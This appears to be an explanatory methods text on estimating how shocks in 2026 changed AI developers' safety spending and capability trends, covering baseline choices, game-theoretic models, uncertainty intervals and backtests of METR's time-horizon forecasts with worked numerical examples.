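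No developer appears to publish consistent figures for its safety spending over time. Anthropic plans to update its measures regularly, but the September release covers computing power for a single week. Analysts therefore can't fit a trend to the spending, compare its growth with rivals', or check whether the safety share was already rising before the shock. To estimate how much the events of summer 2026 added to safety spending, they have to assume a baseline that they can't test against public data.

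### A constant level or a constant share

The most important assumption is whether safety spending would have stayed at the same level or grown with the company. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 and spends 5 of it on safety. After a shock, its budget grows to 300 and its safety spending to 18.

| Assumed path without the shock | Baseline | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constant level of 5 | 5 | +13 |
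| Constant share of 5 per cent | 15 | +3 |
| Share already rising, to 7 per cent | 21 | −3 |

Depending on the baseline, the same 18 can therefore count as a large increase, a small one or a cut. In a fast-growing company, the choice of baseline can matter more than the shock. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety computing had stayed a constant share of that total, spending on it would have grown 3.8-fold without any new commitment to safety.

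A constant level is rarely plausible for the whole safety budget at such a company, but it may suit some parts. The cost of monitoring AI agents rises with the number of agents, while a team that studies how models work internally need not triple when revenue does. If 2 of the original 5 units paid for monitoring and 3 for the research team, the baseline after a threefold expansion is 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, and the estimated effect is +9.

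Safety's share of research computing can also rise without a decision to favour safety. Suppose AI-driven research uses a quarter of Anthropic's research computing and devotes 12 per cent of it to safety, while the remaining research devotes 4 per cent. The overall share is then 6 per cent. If AI-driven research grows to half of the total, the overall share rises to 8 per cent, even though the share within each type of research is unchanged. An analyst who assumed a constant 6 per cent would attribute the extra 2 percentage points to any shock that occurred in the meantime.

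Using a share is also a problem when the shock changes the total budget. If the developer in the table would have had a budget of 330 without the shock, a constant share implies a baseline of 16.5, so the effect is +1.5 instead of +3. A pause can raise the safety share even when safety spending doesn't change. If a company spends 15 out of 300 on safety and then cuts 60 from its capability work, the share rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent. The analyst should therefore apply the baseline share to the budget expected without the shock and report the effect in money, staff time or computing power.

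### Spending brought forward, moved or temporary

A rise in safety spending in the first year after a shock can lead to very different totals. In the following example, a company would have spent 10, 11 and 12 on safety over three years without the shock, but spends 14 in the first year.

| Response to the shock | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
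| Lasting increase | 14 | 15 | 16 | +12 |
| Temporary surge | 14 | 11 | 12 | +4 |
| Spending brought forward | 14 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

After one year, all three responses have an effect of +4. To tell them apart, the analyst must extend the baseline over several years and add up the yearly effects. Bringing spending forward may still be valuable because it finishes the safety work sooner, but the company has not paid for any additional work.

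According to Mathur, Amodei says that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company would probably have fixed some of these later anyway. Its new restricted computing clusters look like a more lasting commitment than its reassignment of employees, since Anthropic will have to maintain the clusters, while the employees can return to their old teams.

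A company can also pay for one kind of safety work by cutting another. If it raises security spending from 3 to 7 and reduces alignment research from 7 to 3, total safety spending stays at 10. Comparing only security spending with its baseline would show an effect of +4, so the analyst needs a baseline for the whole safety budget as well as for its parts. In Anthropic's case, the first few dozen people to move came mainly from capability teams, so this probably took little from other safety work.

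New rules can also change when companies do safety work and what they label as safety. According to UA.News, Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a frontier model does not apply to safety and security research. The company therefore has a reason to schedule safety work for those two weeks and to describe borderline work as safety. Concentrating the work there would make safety computing rise after each new model and fall later, so a yearly estimate based on those two weeks would be too high.

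### Deriving the baseline from incentives

Without a usable data series, an analyst can estimate how much safety spending would have been profitable. This can be done with a game-theoretic model, which calculates what each company would choose if it expected the others to act in their own interest. Removing the shock from the model gives the baseline.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then choose their own additional safety investments and, finally, how much to produce. In the basic version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider benefits from a safer model because it can charge higher fees.

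A firm's cost per unit of production is

cost = a + b ÷ n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures how strongly costs respond to safety, and β measures how quickly additional data reduces accidents. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit its investment creates for others.

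In a simplified version with a single company that pays for both accidents and data, the most profitable amount of data is proportional to

usage^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Safety spending therefore grows with usage, but more slowly. If usage triples and β is 0.5, spending rises by a factor of 3^(2/3), or 2.1. In the earlier example, the baseline is then 10.4, between the constant-level baseline of 5 and the constant-share baseline of 15. The estimated effect is +7.6.

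The direction holds for any positive β, but the amount depends on β's exact value, which nobody has measured for a frontier developer's safety work. The baseline is 12.0 if β is 0.25 and 8.7 if β is 1. Similarly, an incident that makes accidents more costly raises b and hence safety spending, but the analyst can't predict the size of the increase without knowing how much b rose.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a different shock, a legal minimum for safety. In their game, one company creates a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets the minimum, the two companies negotiate how to share the revenue, and then the creator invests, followed by the specialist. Their main finding is that a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe.

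Suppose, in the simplest version of the model, that each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which two companies share equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit of safety at a cost of 1, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8. The creator can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to meet the minimum anyway. The specialist spends 1.8² = 3.24 and still makes a profit of 0.36, while the creator's profit rises to 3.6. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, although the companies' combined safety spending rises from 2 to 3.24. The regulation's effect on the creator's own safety spending is −1.

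If the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the creator and 2.4 from the specialist, the product reaches 2.4 and each company earns 3.36, more than it would without regulation. Both earn more because each benefits from the other's guaranteed investment. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that suitable minimums for both companies can improve both safety and profits.

The predicted amount is fragile here too, because a small change in the minimum decides whether the creator cuts its entire safety budget or none of it. If the minimum is 1.4 and applies only to the specialist, the creator would earn only 2.8 by investing nothing, so it keeps its old investment and the effect is zero. Nobody knows where an actual law would fall on the model's scale.

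Predictions of the direction of a change in safety spending are more robust than predictions of the amount, but they still depend on the model. In Tsoy's analysis, minimum safety levels for either the provider or the firms increase safety investment, and weak regulation doesn't backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model partly to that model's quadratic costs and lack of competition between downstream firms. If both models predict the same direction for a shock, that prediction deserves more confidence than either model's estimate of the amount.

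Both models also assume that companies maximize profit, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which are a major reason for safety work at companies like Anthropic. Amodei describes another motive, which is recruitment. He says rival companies become more interested in adopting a responsible practice when recruits choose Anthropic because of it. If he is right, the baseline should include what a company would spend to attract staff, and a safety commitment by one developer could raise spending at others.

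### Measurements that would improve the baseline

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper led by researchers at the policy organisation GovAI, propose metrics for tracking how AI changes AI research. Several would help with safety spending:

- researcher headcount and how researchers divide their time
- the distribution of computing power between uses
- the capital share of research spending, meaning the part that goes to things like chips instead of labour
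- evaluations, staff surveys and controlled trials that compare how much AI helps with safety and with capability research

Tracking headcount, computing power and the capital share together reduces the risk of mistaking automation for a cut in safety spending. If AI agents replace safety researchers, headcount falls, but the other two measures would show that spending had moved to chips.

Keeping safety's share of spending constant may not preserve the balance between safety and capability research, because AI may not accelerate both equally. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could be harder to accelerate, since its results are harder to measure. Suppose AI doubles the output of capability research but raises that of safety research only 1.5-fold. If a company keeps 5 per cent of its budget on safety, safety's share of its research output would then fall to 3.8 per cent.

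Chan and colleagues think outsiders could feasibly estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. For more sensitive figures, they propose confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. These totals could indicate whether safety shares were generally rising before a shock, though they would not give the baseline for one developer. In the example with a budget of 300, knowing that trend would help an analyst choose between an effect of +3 and one of −3.

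Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of all its computing work, sort the work into capability and other uses, and publish the totals. A log started before a shock would give analysts the pre-shock data they lack today.

The proposal aims to verify a slowdown in capability research, which is easier than measuring safety spending. In its example disclosures, capability research takes 66 per cent of computing power without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. During the slowdown, serving customers takes another 51 per cent, which leaves at most 29 per cent for safety and everything else. Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies try to evade the rules. An error of 6 percentage points would hardly obscure a fall from 66 to 20 per cent, but it would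 be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported for July.

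## How uncertainty bounds are built and stated

An estimated effect needs a bound on its error, and readers need to know which kinds of error the bound includes.

### Six sources of error

The first source of error is the score, which may be imprecise or change in a later revision. The second is the fitted parameters, such as a trend's slope. The third is ordinary variation after T0, because a developer's models land somewhat above or below its trend even without a shock. The other three come from the analyst's assumptions about the trend's form and window, about the date of the shock, and about spillovers to rivals.

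For a trend, standard statistical software reports both a confidence interval for the position of the line and a prediction interval for where a single new model would fall.

| Source of error | Confidence interval for the line | Prediction interval for one model |
|---|---|---|
| The scores | Independent errors in the earlier scores | Also the new model's error, if it is of the usual size |
| The fitted parameters | Included | Included |
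| Ordinary variation after T0 | Not included | Included |
| Form of the trend and window | Not included | Not included |
| Date of the shock | Not included | Not included |
| Spillovers | Not included | Not included |

### The line and the single model

To judge one release after a shock, an analyst needs the prediction interval, because Y(0) is the score of one particular model that the developer would have released. For a straight line, the two variances are

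variance of the line = s² × [1/n + (t* − mean t)² ÷ Sxx]

prediction variance = s² × [1 + 1/n + (t* − mean t)² ÷ Sxx]

Here n is the number of earlier scores, t* is the date of the forecast, mean t is the average date of the earlier scores, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of their dates from that average. The scatter s² is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line, divided by n − 2. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the new model's own variation.

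The ECI example used five record-setting models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to obtain a baseline of 130.1 for 17 December 2024. In that fit, s is about 1.03 points, 1/n is 0.2 and the last term is about 0.75. With only five scores, a 95 per cent interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 in a large sample:

line: 3.18 × 1.03 × √0.95 = ±3.2 points

single model: 3.18 × 1.03 × √1.95 = ±4.6 points

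The prediction interval for the baseline runs from 125.5 to 134.7. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, which is 8.0 to 17.2 points above the baseline.

The last term grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the middle of the window. At twice the distance, it would be 3 instead of 0.75, and the prediction interval would widen to ±6.7 points.

With unlimited earlier scores, the interval for the line would shrink to nothing, but the prediction interval would still be about ±2 points because of the noise in the single later score. *Confidence Intervals of Treatment Effects in Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Li, Shen and Zhou, 2022) describes the same limit for baselines built from comparison units. An analyst can reduce the noise by averaging the scores of several models released after the shock, if the effect is the same for all of them.

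Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the trend is wrong. The alternative baseline for o1, which starts from GPT-4 and rises 8 points a year, is 139.9, above the upper limit of 134.7. The interval is valid only if a single straight line describes the whole period and the errors around it are independent.

### Records and correlated errors

The ±4.6 points are probably too narrow even if the trend is straight, because the fit uses only models that set a record. If three developers release equally capable models, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score is on average 1.7 points too high and has a standard error of only 1.5 points. A line fitted to such records is too high as a baseline for one particular developer, and the scatter around it understates how much that developer's scores vary.

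Errors can also be correlated. If a benchmark that favours reasoning enters the index, it may raise the scores of several recent models together. The fitted line then follows the shared error, so s stays small. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The average of five scores is then only as precise as an average of 2.2 independent ones, but the standard formula still uses five.

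The published score errors suggest that the ECI has this problem. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 (interval 148.8 to 157.2) and GPT-4 a score of 125.8 (interval 118.6 to 130.4). If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard errors are roughly 2 and 3 points. Independent errors of that size would usually scatter the five scores at least twice as widely as they did. The small scatter could be luck, but shared errors would also produce it.

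### Score errors and revisions

The interval for GPT-5.2 extends 3.3 points below the score and 5.1 above it. A likely reason for the longer upper side is that a model near the top of most benchmarks could be considerably better without scoring much higher on them. The interval for GPT-5.1, released a month earlier, is less than half as wide, from 148.4 to 151.9.

The difference between these two models is 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±4.5 if their errors are independent. If both models took the same tests, they share part of the error, and that part cancels out of the difference. The published intervals do not show how much cancels. An analyst with the underlying scores can find out by repeating the whole estimate on random selections of benchmarks, as Anthropic did for its own index, and recording how much the effect varies.

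Score errors may also explain why the o1 example gave such different slopes. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130.00 and GPT-5 at exactly 150.00, with no intervals, which suggests these two models fix the scale. In that case, based on GPT-4's interval alone, the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be from −0.4 to 11.4 points, or −0.3 to 9.0 points a year. That range includes both the 3.3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 8 points a year from the longer record.

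Revisions can change many scores at once. In March 2026 METR corrected its time horizons, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. An analyst who compared a score cut by 20 per cent with a baseline fitted to uncorrected scores would find an apparent delay of about a month and a half, even if there had been no shock. All scores in an estimate should therefore come from the same version of the measure.

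### Two separate errors in a synthetic control

A synthetic control has no fitted line, so the formula for the prediction variance does not apply. Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2021), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, split its error into two parts:

error of the baseline = error from the estimated weights + noise after the shock

One method bounds each of the two errors separately and adds the bounds. If each bound has at most a 2.5 per cent probability of failing, the probability that at least one fails is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are related.

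To bound the uncertainty from the weights, the method simulates random errors based on the errors before the shock. For each simulated error, it calculates how far the baseline could move while the weights still meet their constraints. The spread of these movements gives the bound.

The noise after the shock is harder to bound, because no one can observe the score the affected developer would have had without the shock. Cattaneo and colleagues offer three approaches, all guided by the errors before the shock. The most cautious assumes only that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. With a standard deviation of 1 point, this gives a 95 per cent bound of ±2.7 points, compared with ±2.0 for an exactly normal error. The second assumes the errors keep the same shape and only their average and spread can change. The third estimates the upper and lower limits directly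 by quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the data instead of the average.

Suppose the estimated effect is −3 points, the weights contribute an error of at most ±1.5 and the later noise at most ±2.5, each with 97.5 per cent probability. Adding these bounds gives an interval from −7 to +1, so the shock may have done no harm. If the two errors were independent and normal, a 95 per cent interval would run only from about −5.5 to −0.5. Li and colleagues criticize the method because it guarantees only a minimum coverage and may produce intervals that are wider than necessary. They propose a bootstrap, which estimates the error distribution by repeatedly resampling the residuals (the differences between actual and fitted scores). But the bootstrap is justified only with many comparison units and periods, so it is of little use with three rivals and eight models.

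Cattaneo and colleagues recommend treating the second bound as a sensitivity analysis and calculating how large the later noise would have to be for the interval to include zero. In the example, it would have to be 1.5 points. If the synthetic control typically missed the developer's score by 1 point before the shock, an error of 1.5 points would not be unusual, and the estimated loss would be weak evidence of harm.

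### Conformal intervals

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, build an interval by testing many possible effects. For each candidate effect, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Subtract the candidate from the score after the shock, which gives the score the developer would have had without the shock if the candidate were true.
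2. Fit the baseline to all the scores, including the adjusted one.
3. Calculate the p-value, which for a single score after the shock is the share of all residuals at least as large as that score's, ignoring signs.

The interval consists of the candidates whose p-value is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a developer led its rivals' average by 3, 5, 4, 6 and 4 points on five dates before a shock, and by 1 point afterwards. The earlier lead averaged 4.4 points, so the estimated effect is −3.4 points. The analyst assumes that the lead would have varied around a constant level without the shock.

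If the true effect were zero, the six leads would average 3.8 points. The last lead would be 2.8 points below this average, further from it than any other, so the p-value is 1/6. If the true effect were −3, the last lead would have been 4 without the shock, and no other lead would have a smaller residual, so the p-value is 1. Excluding every candidate effect with a p-value of 1/6 leaves those from −5.5 to −1.

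This is only an 83 per cent interval, because it has up to a 1 in 6 chance of excluding the true effect. With six residuals, no p-value can be lower than 1/6, so a 95 per cent interval would have to include every possible effect. A 95 per cent interval can exclude an effect only if there are at least 19 scores from before the shock. A developer with eight comparable earlier models can have an interval of at most 89 per cent.

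If the residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, the stated probability is exact even if the baseline model is wrong. But a steadily growing lead would violate this condition if the baseline ignored the growth, because the latest residuals would tend to be the largest. A change in precision, such as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, would also violate it.

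When errors persist from one period to the next, Chernozhukov and colleagues shift the whole series of residuals along in time instead of shuffling them, which preserves the order of neighbouring errors. The result is then approximate, and it requires an accurate baseline and errors whose distribution stays the same over time, with little connection between those in distant periods. The shock can change the developer's score, but the method assumes it doesn't change the size of the random variation around that score.

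Unlike the placebo test on other states in the California study, this method does not require the shock to hit a developer at random. It also needs a good model only for the affected developer, not for every rival.

### Allowing for an unknown bias

All these intervals depend on the baseline being right on average. If two developers' trends would have diverged even without the shock, more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Analysts can instead state how large the bias could be and report every effect compatible with that limit.

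*How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) applies this idea to gun laws in three US states by limiting how much crime rates could vary across time and place. An analyst can do the same for the export-ban example, in which the affected developer gained 4 points in six months and an unaffected rival gained 9. If the affected developer's usual gain is 7 points, the analyst might assume that it would have gained between 5 and 9 without the ban, which puts the effect between −5 and −1 points. If the analyst instead assumes a gain within 2 points of the rival's, the effect is between −7 and −3.

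An analyst who accepts both assumptions is left with a range of −5 to −3. Such a range follows entirely from the assumptions, so it has no most likely value and no probability attached. If the ranges from the two assumptions did not overlap, at least one assumption would be wrong.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, base the limit on what happened before the shock. Their relative-magnitudes bound is

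largest divergence per period after the shock ≤ M̄ × largest divergence per period before it

The analyst chooses M̄. A value of 1 means that the trends could diverge by no more than their largest divergence in the pre-shock window. In the export-ban example, difference-in-differences gave an effect of −5 points. Suppose the two developers' six-month gains had previously differed by at most 2 points.

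| M̄ | Allowed divergence in six months | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | ±1 | −6 to −4 |
| 1 | ±2 | −7 to −3 |
| 2 | ±4 | −9 to −1 |
| 3 | ±6 | −11 to +1 |

The range reaches zero when M̄ is 2.5. This breakdown value measures how wrong the assumption of parallel trends has to be before the ban's apparent harm could disappear. In an example from *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), the breakdown value is about 2. The range widens with time because the limit applies to each period. With M̄ at 1, the allowed divergence is ±2 points after six months and ±4 after a year.

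These ranges leave out random error. If the estimate of −5 also has a statistical error of ±2 points, simply adding that error to the range for an M̄ of 1 widens it to −9 to −1, and the breakdown value falls to 1.5. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the earlier divergence, which is hard to measure from a few imprecise scores.

A second bound suits developers whose trends were drifting apart steadily. It assumes that the drift continues and that its pace changes by at most M points per period. Suppose the affected developer had been gaining 1 point more than its rival every six months. Accounting for that drift changes the estimated effect from −5 to −6. If M is 0.5, the range after six months is −6.5 to −5.5, which excludes the original estimate of −5. The allowed deviation from the steady drift grows from ±0.5 points after six months to ±1.5 after a year and ±3 after 18 months.

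The choice of limit matters as much as the formula. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalizes the relative-magnitudes bound so that an analyst can use other measures of earlier divergence, such as the average instead of the largest. If the earlier divergences were 2, 0.5 and 0.5 points, using the average would halve the bound. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that a bound based on the past can be misleadingly narrow. If the two developers' gains had never differed by more than 0.2 points before the shock, even an M̄ of 2 would allow a range of only −5.4 to −4.6. But that calm period may reveal little about how they would respond to a new training method afterwards. A fixed limit, such as ±3 points, avoids this problem, but it also fails if the true divergence is larger.

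A fixed limit seems better for the summer of 2026, because the leading developers' earlier scores do not show how far near-simultaneous pauses could make their trends diverge.

Analysts can treat the remaining assumptions in the same way. If the shock might have changed the rival's score by anything from −1 to +1 point, the range widens by 1 point at each end. If the date of the shock is uncertain, analysts can repeat the estimate for each plausible date and report the lowest and highest results. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run lasted between 10 days and almost seven weeks. If the score normally rises by 14 points a year, a complete halt of that length would leave it between 0.4 and 1.9 points lower.

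### From a bound in points to a bound in months

If the baseline's slope is certain, an analyst can convert each bound separately from points lost to months of delay. At 14 points a year, a loss of 3 points with bounds of 1 and 5 becomes a delay of 2.6 months with bounds of 0.9 and 4.3.

An uncertain slope makes the bounds on the delay asymmetric, because the delay is the loss divided by the slope, and lowering the slope changes the result more than raising it by the same amount. Suppose the loss is exactly 3 points, but the slope could be anywhere from 10 to 18 points a year. The delay is then 2.0 months at the steepest slope and 3.6 at the flattest. The upper limit is 1.0 month above the central estimate of 2.6 months, and the lower limit is 0.6 below it. If the loss could also be anywhere from 1 to 5 points, the delay could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.0 months.

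This calculation applies when the loss and the slope come from separate data, for instance when the loss is measured against rivals. If both come from the developer's own trend, a steeper slope also raises the baseline and increases the loss. Suppose a developer has gained 4 points in the six months since its last score before the shock. At 14 points a year it should have gained 7, so it is again 3 points, or 2.6 months, behind. At 10 points a year it is 1 point, or 1.2 months, behind, and at 18 it is 5 points, or 3.3 months, behind. The range now extends further below the central estimate than above it. The analyst should therefore calculate the delay separately for each plausible slope instead of combining the extremes of two intervals.

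When the slope could be zero, a bound in months may have no upper limit. For example, the error in GPT-4's score gives a slope range of −0.3 to 9.0 points a year. With a baseline that starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 was about 11 months ahead of the trend at the steepest slope. As the slope approaches zero, the lead in months grows without limit, while the gap in points stays between about 8 and 13.

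### What a complete statement contains

A complete statement of a bound gives the measure and its version, the comparison date, the definition of the shock and T0, and the data and method behind the baseline. It identifies the interval as a confidence interval, a prediction interval or a range based on assumptions, with its probability if it has one. It also lists the errors the interval leaves out and shows how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions, with a breakdown value if possible. If the analyst chose the method after seeing the result, the statement should include that too.

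For o1, such a statement could read as follows. On the version of the ECI that gives o1 a score of 142.7, o1 was 12.6 points above its baseline on 17 December 2024 (95 per cent prediction interval 8.0 to 17.2). The shock is the arrival of reasoning models. The baseline, chosen after o1's score was public, is a straight line fitted to the five record scores from March 2023 to June 2024. The interval assumes independent errors and doesn't account for errors shared across scores, the selection of record-setting models or the choice of trend. With a baseline that starts from GPT-4's score and rises 8 points a year, the gap falls to 2.8 points.

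## How uncertainty bounds are checked

If an analyst's 90 per cent intervals are right, they contain the true value in nine cases out of ten. This is hard to check for a counterfactual baseline, because nobody observes what would have happened without the shock. An analyst can only test the intervals where no shock occurred, either on earlier dates or on other developers. There, the actual value is also the no-shock value, so a good estimator should report an effect close to zero.

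### The rolling backtest

A rolling backtest repeats the forecast at many past dates:

1. Choose a past date and set aside all later data.
2. Fit the baseline and its interval to the data that remain.
3. Forecast the score at a later date, for example six months ahead.
4. Record whether the actual score fell inside the interval.
5. Move to the next date and start again.

The share of intervals that contained the actual score is an estimate of their coverage. The forecasts should extend as far ahead as the real estimate will, because a method that works well over two months can fail over twelve.

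The analyst should also use the scores as they stood on each past date, because later revisions contain information that a forecaster at the time did not have, which makes the backtest too easy. A backtest on METR's time-horizon series covers only the models METR chose to measure and had time for. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several recent models without a published time horizon, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The backtest also can't properly score a forecast above METR's 16-hour limit. If the forecast interval runs from 10 to 30 hours and the model's true horizon is 50, the analyst may never find out that the forecast missed.

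### Placebo dates and placebo developers

A placebo date is a false date for the shock, set early enough that the whole test ends before the real one. The analyst runs the full estimator as if the shock had happened then. Suppose the estimated effect of a real pause is −3 points, and five placebo dates give +1.2, −0.8, +2.5, −3.4 and +0.6. One of the false effects, −3.4, is larger in size than the real estimate, so −3 is within the range of errors the method makes when there is no shock.

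Botosaru and colleagues point out that a placebo effect near zero means only that there is too little evidence to reject the method's assumptions. When scores are noisy, it is weak evidence that those assumptions hold. For example, if a baseline is always 1.5 points too high and each placebo estimate has a standard error of 2 points, a single test at the 5 per cent level detects the bias only about 12 per cent of the time.

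A placebo developer is a comparison developer that the analyst treats as if the shock had hit it. The analyst removes the affected developer, builds a baseline for the placebo developer from the others, and calculates the placebo developer's "effect" after T0. After doing this for every comparison developer, the analyst ranks the affected developer's estimated effect among the placebo effects. Abadie and colleagues did the same with 38 states in the California tobacco study.

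Arkhangelsky and Imbens call this reasoning design-based, because the uncertainty comes from which unit received the treatment. The reasoning gives an exact probability only if the shock was equally likely to hit any of the developers. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that without random assignment, the ranking may need to be interpreted more qualitatively. An export ban aimed at Chinese companies would not have hit Anthropic, so the placebo effect estimated for Anthropic shows how noisy the method is but does not give a valid p-value.

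### The arithmetic of small samples

With six comparison developers, the real effect can at best rank first out of seven. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14, whether the estimated loss is 3 points or 30. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 comparison developers, more than the number of companies near the frontier.

An analyst can get more placebo effects by combining the two tests. For example, six developers and five dates give 30. But an industry-wide advance affects all six developers at once, so the 30 effects may contain little more information than five would.

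Backtests have the same difficulty. Suppose an analyst's intervals are supposed to have 95 per cent coverage, and all ten backtests succeed. If the true coverage were only 80 per cent, ten successes out of ten would still happen with probability

0.8^10 = 0.107

or about 11 per cent of the time. It takes 14 successes in a row to push this probability below 5 per cent, and 29 to do the same for a true coverage of 90 per cent. The reverse error is also easy to make. Intervals with a true coverage of 95 per cent miss at least two outcomes out of ten about 9 per cent of the time, so two misses do not prove that they are too narrow.

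These figures assume that the ten results are independent. If the analyst issues a one-year forecast every three months, consecutive forecasts share nine months. Ten such forecasts cover three and a quarter years, so at most three of them do not overlap with each other. Intervals with 80 per cent coverage contain all three of those outcomes about half the time.

### A backtest of METR's trend

METR's time horizon provides a real test, because METR published a trend in March 2025 and has measured many models since. In the current version of the paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so the forecast for that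 date is

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

METR (2026) gives the actual horizon of Opus 4.6 as 11 hours and 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, almost four times the forecast. The table applies the same doubling time to four later models. The third column starts every forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the last column starts each forecast from the model in the row above.

| Model and release date | Measured (minutes) | Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast from the previous model |
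|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 121 | 71 | 71 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 | 104 | 177 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 | 150 | 308 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 | 191 | 409 |

All the forecasts are too low. Those that restart from the latest model are much closer, and the one for Opus 4.5 is only 4 per cent too low. An analyst who tested the trend over three or four months might have accepted it, but the errors compound to a factor of 3.8 over a year.

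The interval for the doubling time does not account for the forecast's error. With a doubling time of 166 days, the horizon would have reached 254 minutes, and with 240 days it would have reached 163 minutes. This range covers only the uncertainty in the slope, so it is not a prediction interval for a single model. Kwa and colleagues wrote that real forecasts would have larger errors than their simple extrapolation, and gave possible changes in the trend, which their statistical intervals left out, as one of the main reasons.

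Measurement choices could explain part of the gap between the forecast and the measured horizon of Opus 4.6. METR found that the horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes if only the private tasks count, mostly because the model did very well on a few public ones. That is still more than twice the forecast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lower recent horizons by up to 35 per cent.

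A strict backtest would also use the figures available at the time. The 207-day estimate comes from a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) that includes o3, a model from April 2025. The first version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), written in May, cites METR's doubling time as 212 days. A forecast from those two numbers gives 155 minutes for February 2026, so the later revisions made the trend look slightly better than it was.

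### A shock or a poor baseline

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models after enlarging its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the window's start date and, for recent windows, also on the set of tasks.

| Window starts in | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Forecast for Opus 4.6, new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
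| 2019 | 196 | 197 | 203 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 375 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 899 |

The revision lowered the horizons of two early GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the backtest, GPT-5 was 42 per cent above the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the old tasks and more than 100 per cent above it on the new tasks.

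The measured 719 minutes lie between the forecasts from the two shorter windows, but neither counts as a successful forecast because both fits include models released up to November 2025. A forecaster in the spring of 2025 could have used Kwa and colleagues' estimate of a 143-day doubling time, based on 2024 models alone, which gives a forecast of 321 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

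A poor baseline seems to have caused the miss. No dated outside event after February 2025 explains it, and the first forecast was already far too low after 51 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable share of compute. If that is right, the change began with the reasoning models of 2024, within the period METR used to fit its line. Starting that period in 2024 would have helped, but a baseline that extends the 89-day doubling time could soon be too high.

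It is safer to exclude a period from the backtest only if the analyst listed the event as a shock before seeing how the forecast performed. Otherwise, an analyst could call the arrival of reasoning models a shock after the fact and drop the forecasts that failed. This would make almost any interval look reliable, since some event can explain nearly every miss.

### How other forecasts have fared

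People's forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too low. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the following summer. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best model to score about 13 per cent, and it scored about 50. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, they expected about 57 per cent, and the best score was about 68.

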